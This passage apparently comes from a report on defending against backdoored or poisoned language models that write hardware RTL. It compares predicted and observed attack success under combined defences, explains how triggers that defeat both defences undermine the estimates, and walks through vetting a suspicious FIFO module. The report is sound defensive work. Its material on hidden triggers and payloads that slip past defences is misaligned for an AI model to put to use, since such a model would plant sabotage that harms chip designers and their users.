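The predictions for individual designs are much less accurate:

| Design | Qwen, predicted | Qwen, observed | CodeLlama, predicted | CodeLlama, observed |
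| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UART | 36% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| PIC | 76% | 72% | 72% | 64% |
| AES | 24.6% | 28% | 34.6% | 36% |
| RSA | 11.5% | 28% | 19.2% | 32% |
| SRAM | 48% | 16% | 67.4% | 32% |

For RSA, the two defences together did worse than the formula predicts, and for SRAM they did much better. The formula's errors partly cancel in the overall average. Chance could explain some of the differences because there were so few prompts per design, but a company designing encryption circuits would still be unwise to rely on the predicted 11.5%.

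Defences are especially likely to fail together if they depend on the same assumption. Both paraphrasing and SCD work best when the trigger is in wording that does not affect the circuit. Suppose that 10% of attacks use a signal name that neither defence removes, and that each defence independently stops 95% of the others. Each defence would fail against 14.5% of attacks on its own. Multiplying those rates gives an estimate that 2.1% of attacks would get past both, but the true figure would be 10.2%, because the signal-name attacks always succeed. A company therefore has to test the exact combination of defences it plans to use, including against triggers that are expected to defeat both.

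### Taking one suspicious module through acceptance

Suppose an automated flow has written a 110-line FIFO (a data queue), and the module has passed its generated tests. A reviewer notices that the code compares incoming data with a fixed value that is not in the specification.

The engineer starts by finding out where the module came from. The flow should have recorded which model and adapter wrote the RTL, which model wrote the tests, and the full prompt, including any retrieved passages. Looking this up takes minutes with those records and may be impossible without them. If the adapter came from a public site, it is a possible cause even if its signature is valid, because it could have been poisoned before its supplier signed it.

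Next, the engineer has an independent model write the FIFO again. This model should come from another developer and start from a different checkpoint. The new prompt should leave out the retrieved passages and change the signal names, in case the passages or the original names contain the trigger. This is cheap, since the flow built by Yin and colleagues used at most 22 model calls and $1.22 for a whole design. If the new FIFO lacks the fixed value, the original looks more suspicious. But the two models may have learned from the same public dataset, and either can make mistakes unrelated to poisoning. In Yin and colleagues' flow, GPT-5.4 completed all seven designs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five.

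Comparing the design with a trusted reference can show whether the fixed value matters. An engineer can write a simple model of a queue and check the FIFO against it with a formal tool. For a processor, an existing simulator may serve as the reference, as it did for the first version of Design Conductor. Most of the effort is the engineer's time, probably a few hours for a FIFO and far more for a large block. The engineer should also write or review the script that sets up the comparison. References can also be wrong, and Yin and colleagues identified problems with seven of VerilogEval's 156 tasks, including one whose reference design behaves incorrectly.

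If the check shows that the FIFO loses a byte whenever the fixed value arrives, the engineer looks for any other logic that the specification does not explain, including signals that never affect an output. Yang and colleagues describe such manual inspection as expensive. A flow that writes 780 lines in about 13 minutes can produce code faster than people can read it carefully, so a company may have to reserve full inspection for suspicious or security-critical modules. A reader can still miss a payload that looks useful, and the engineer cannot tell from the code alone whether the lost byte was sabotage or a mistake. The company should reject the module in either case and keep it as evidence.

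If the second FIFO passes the same checks, the engineer can approve it. The approval record should contain the hash of the RTL, the reference, the scripts, the tool versions, the results, any remaining doubts and the name of the person who approved it. This takes a few minutes. The approval covers only that exact file. If an agent later edits the module to make it faster, the hash will change and the engineer will have to check the new version, using the approved one as a reference.
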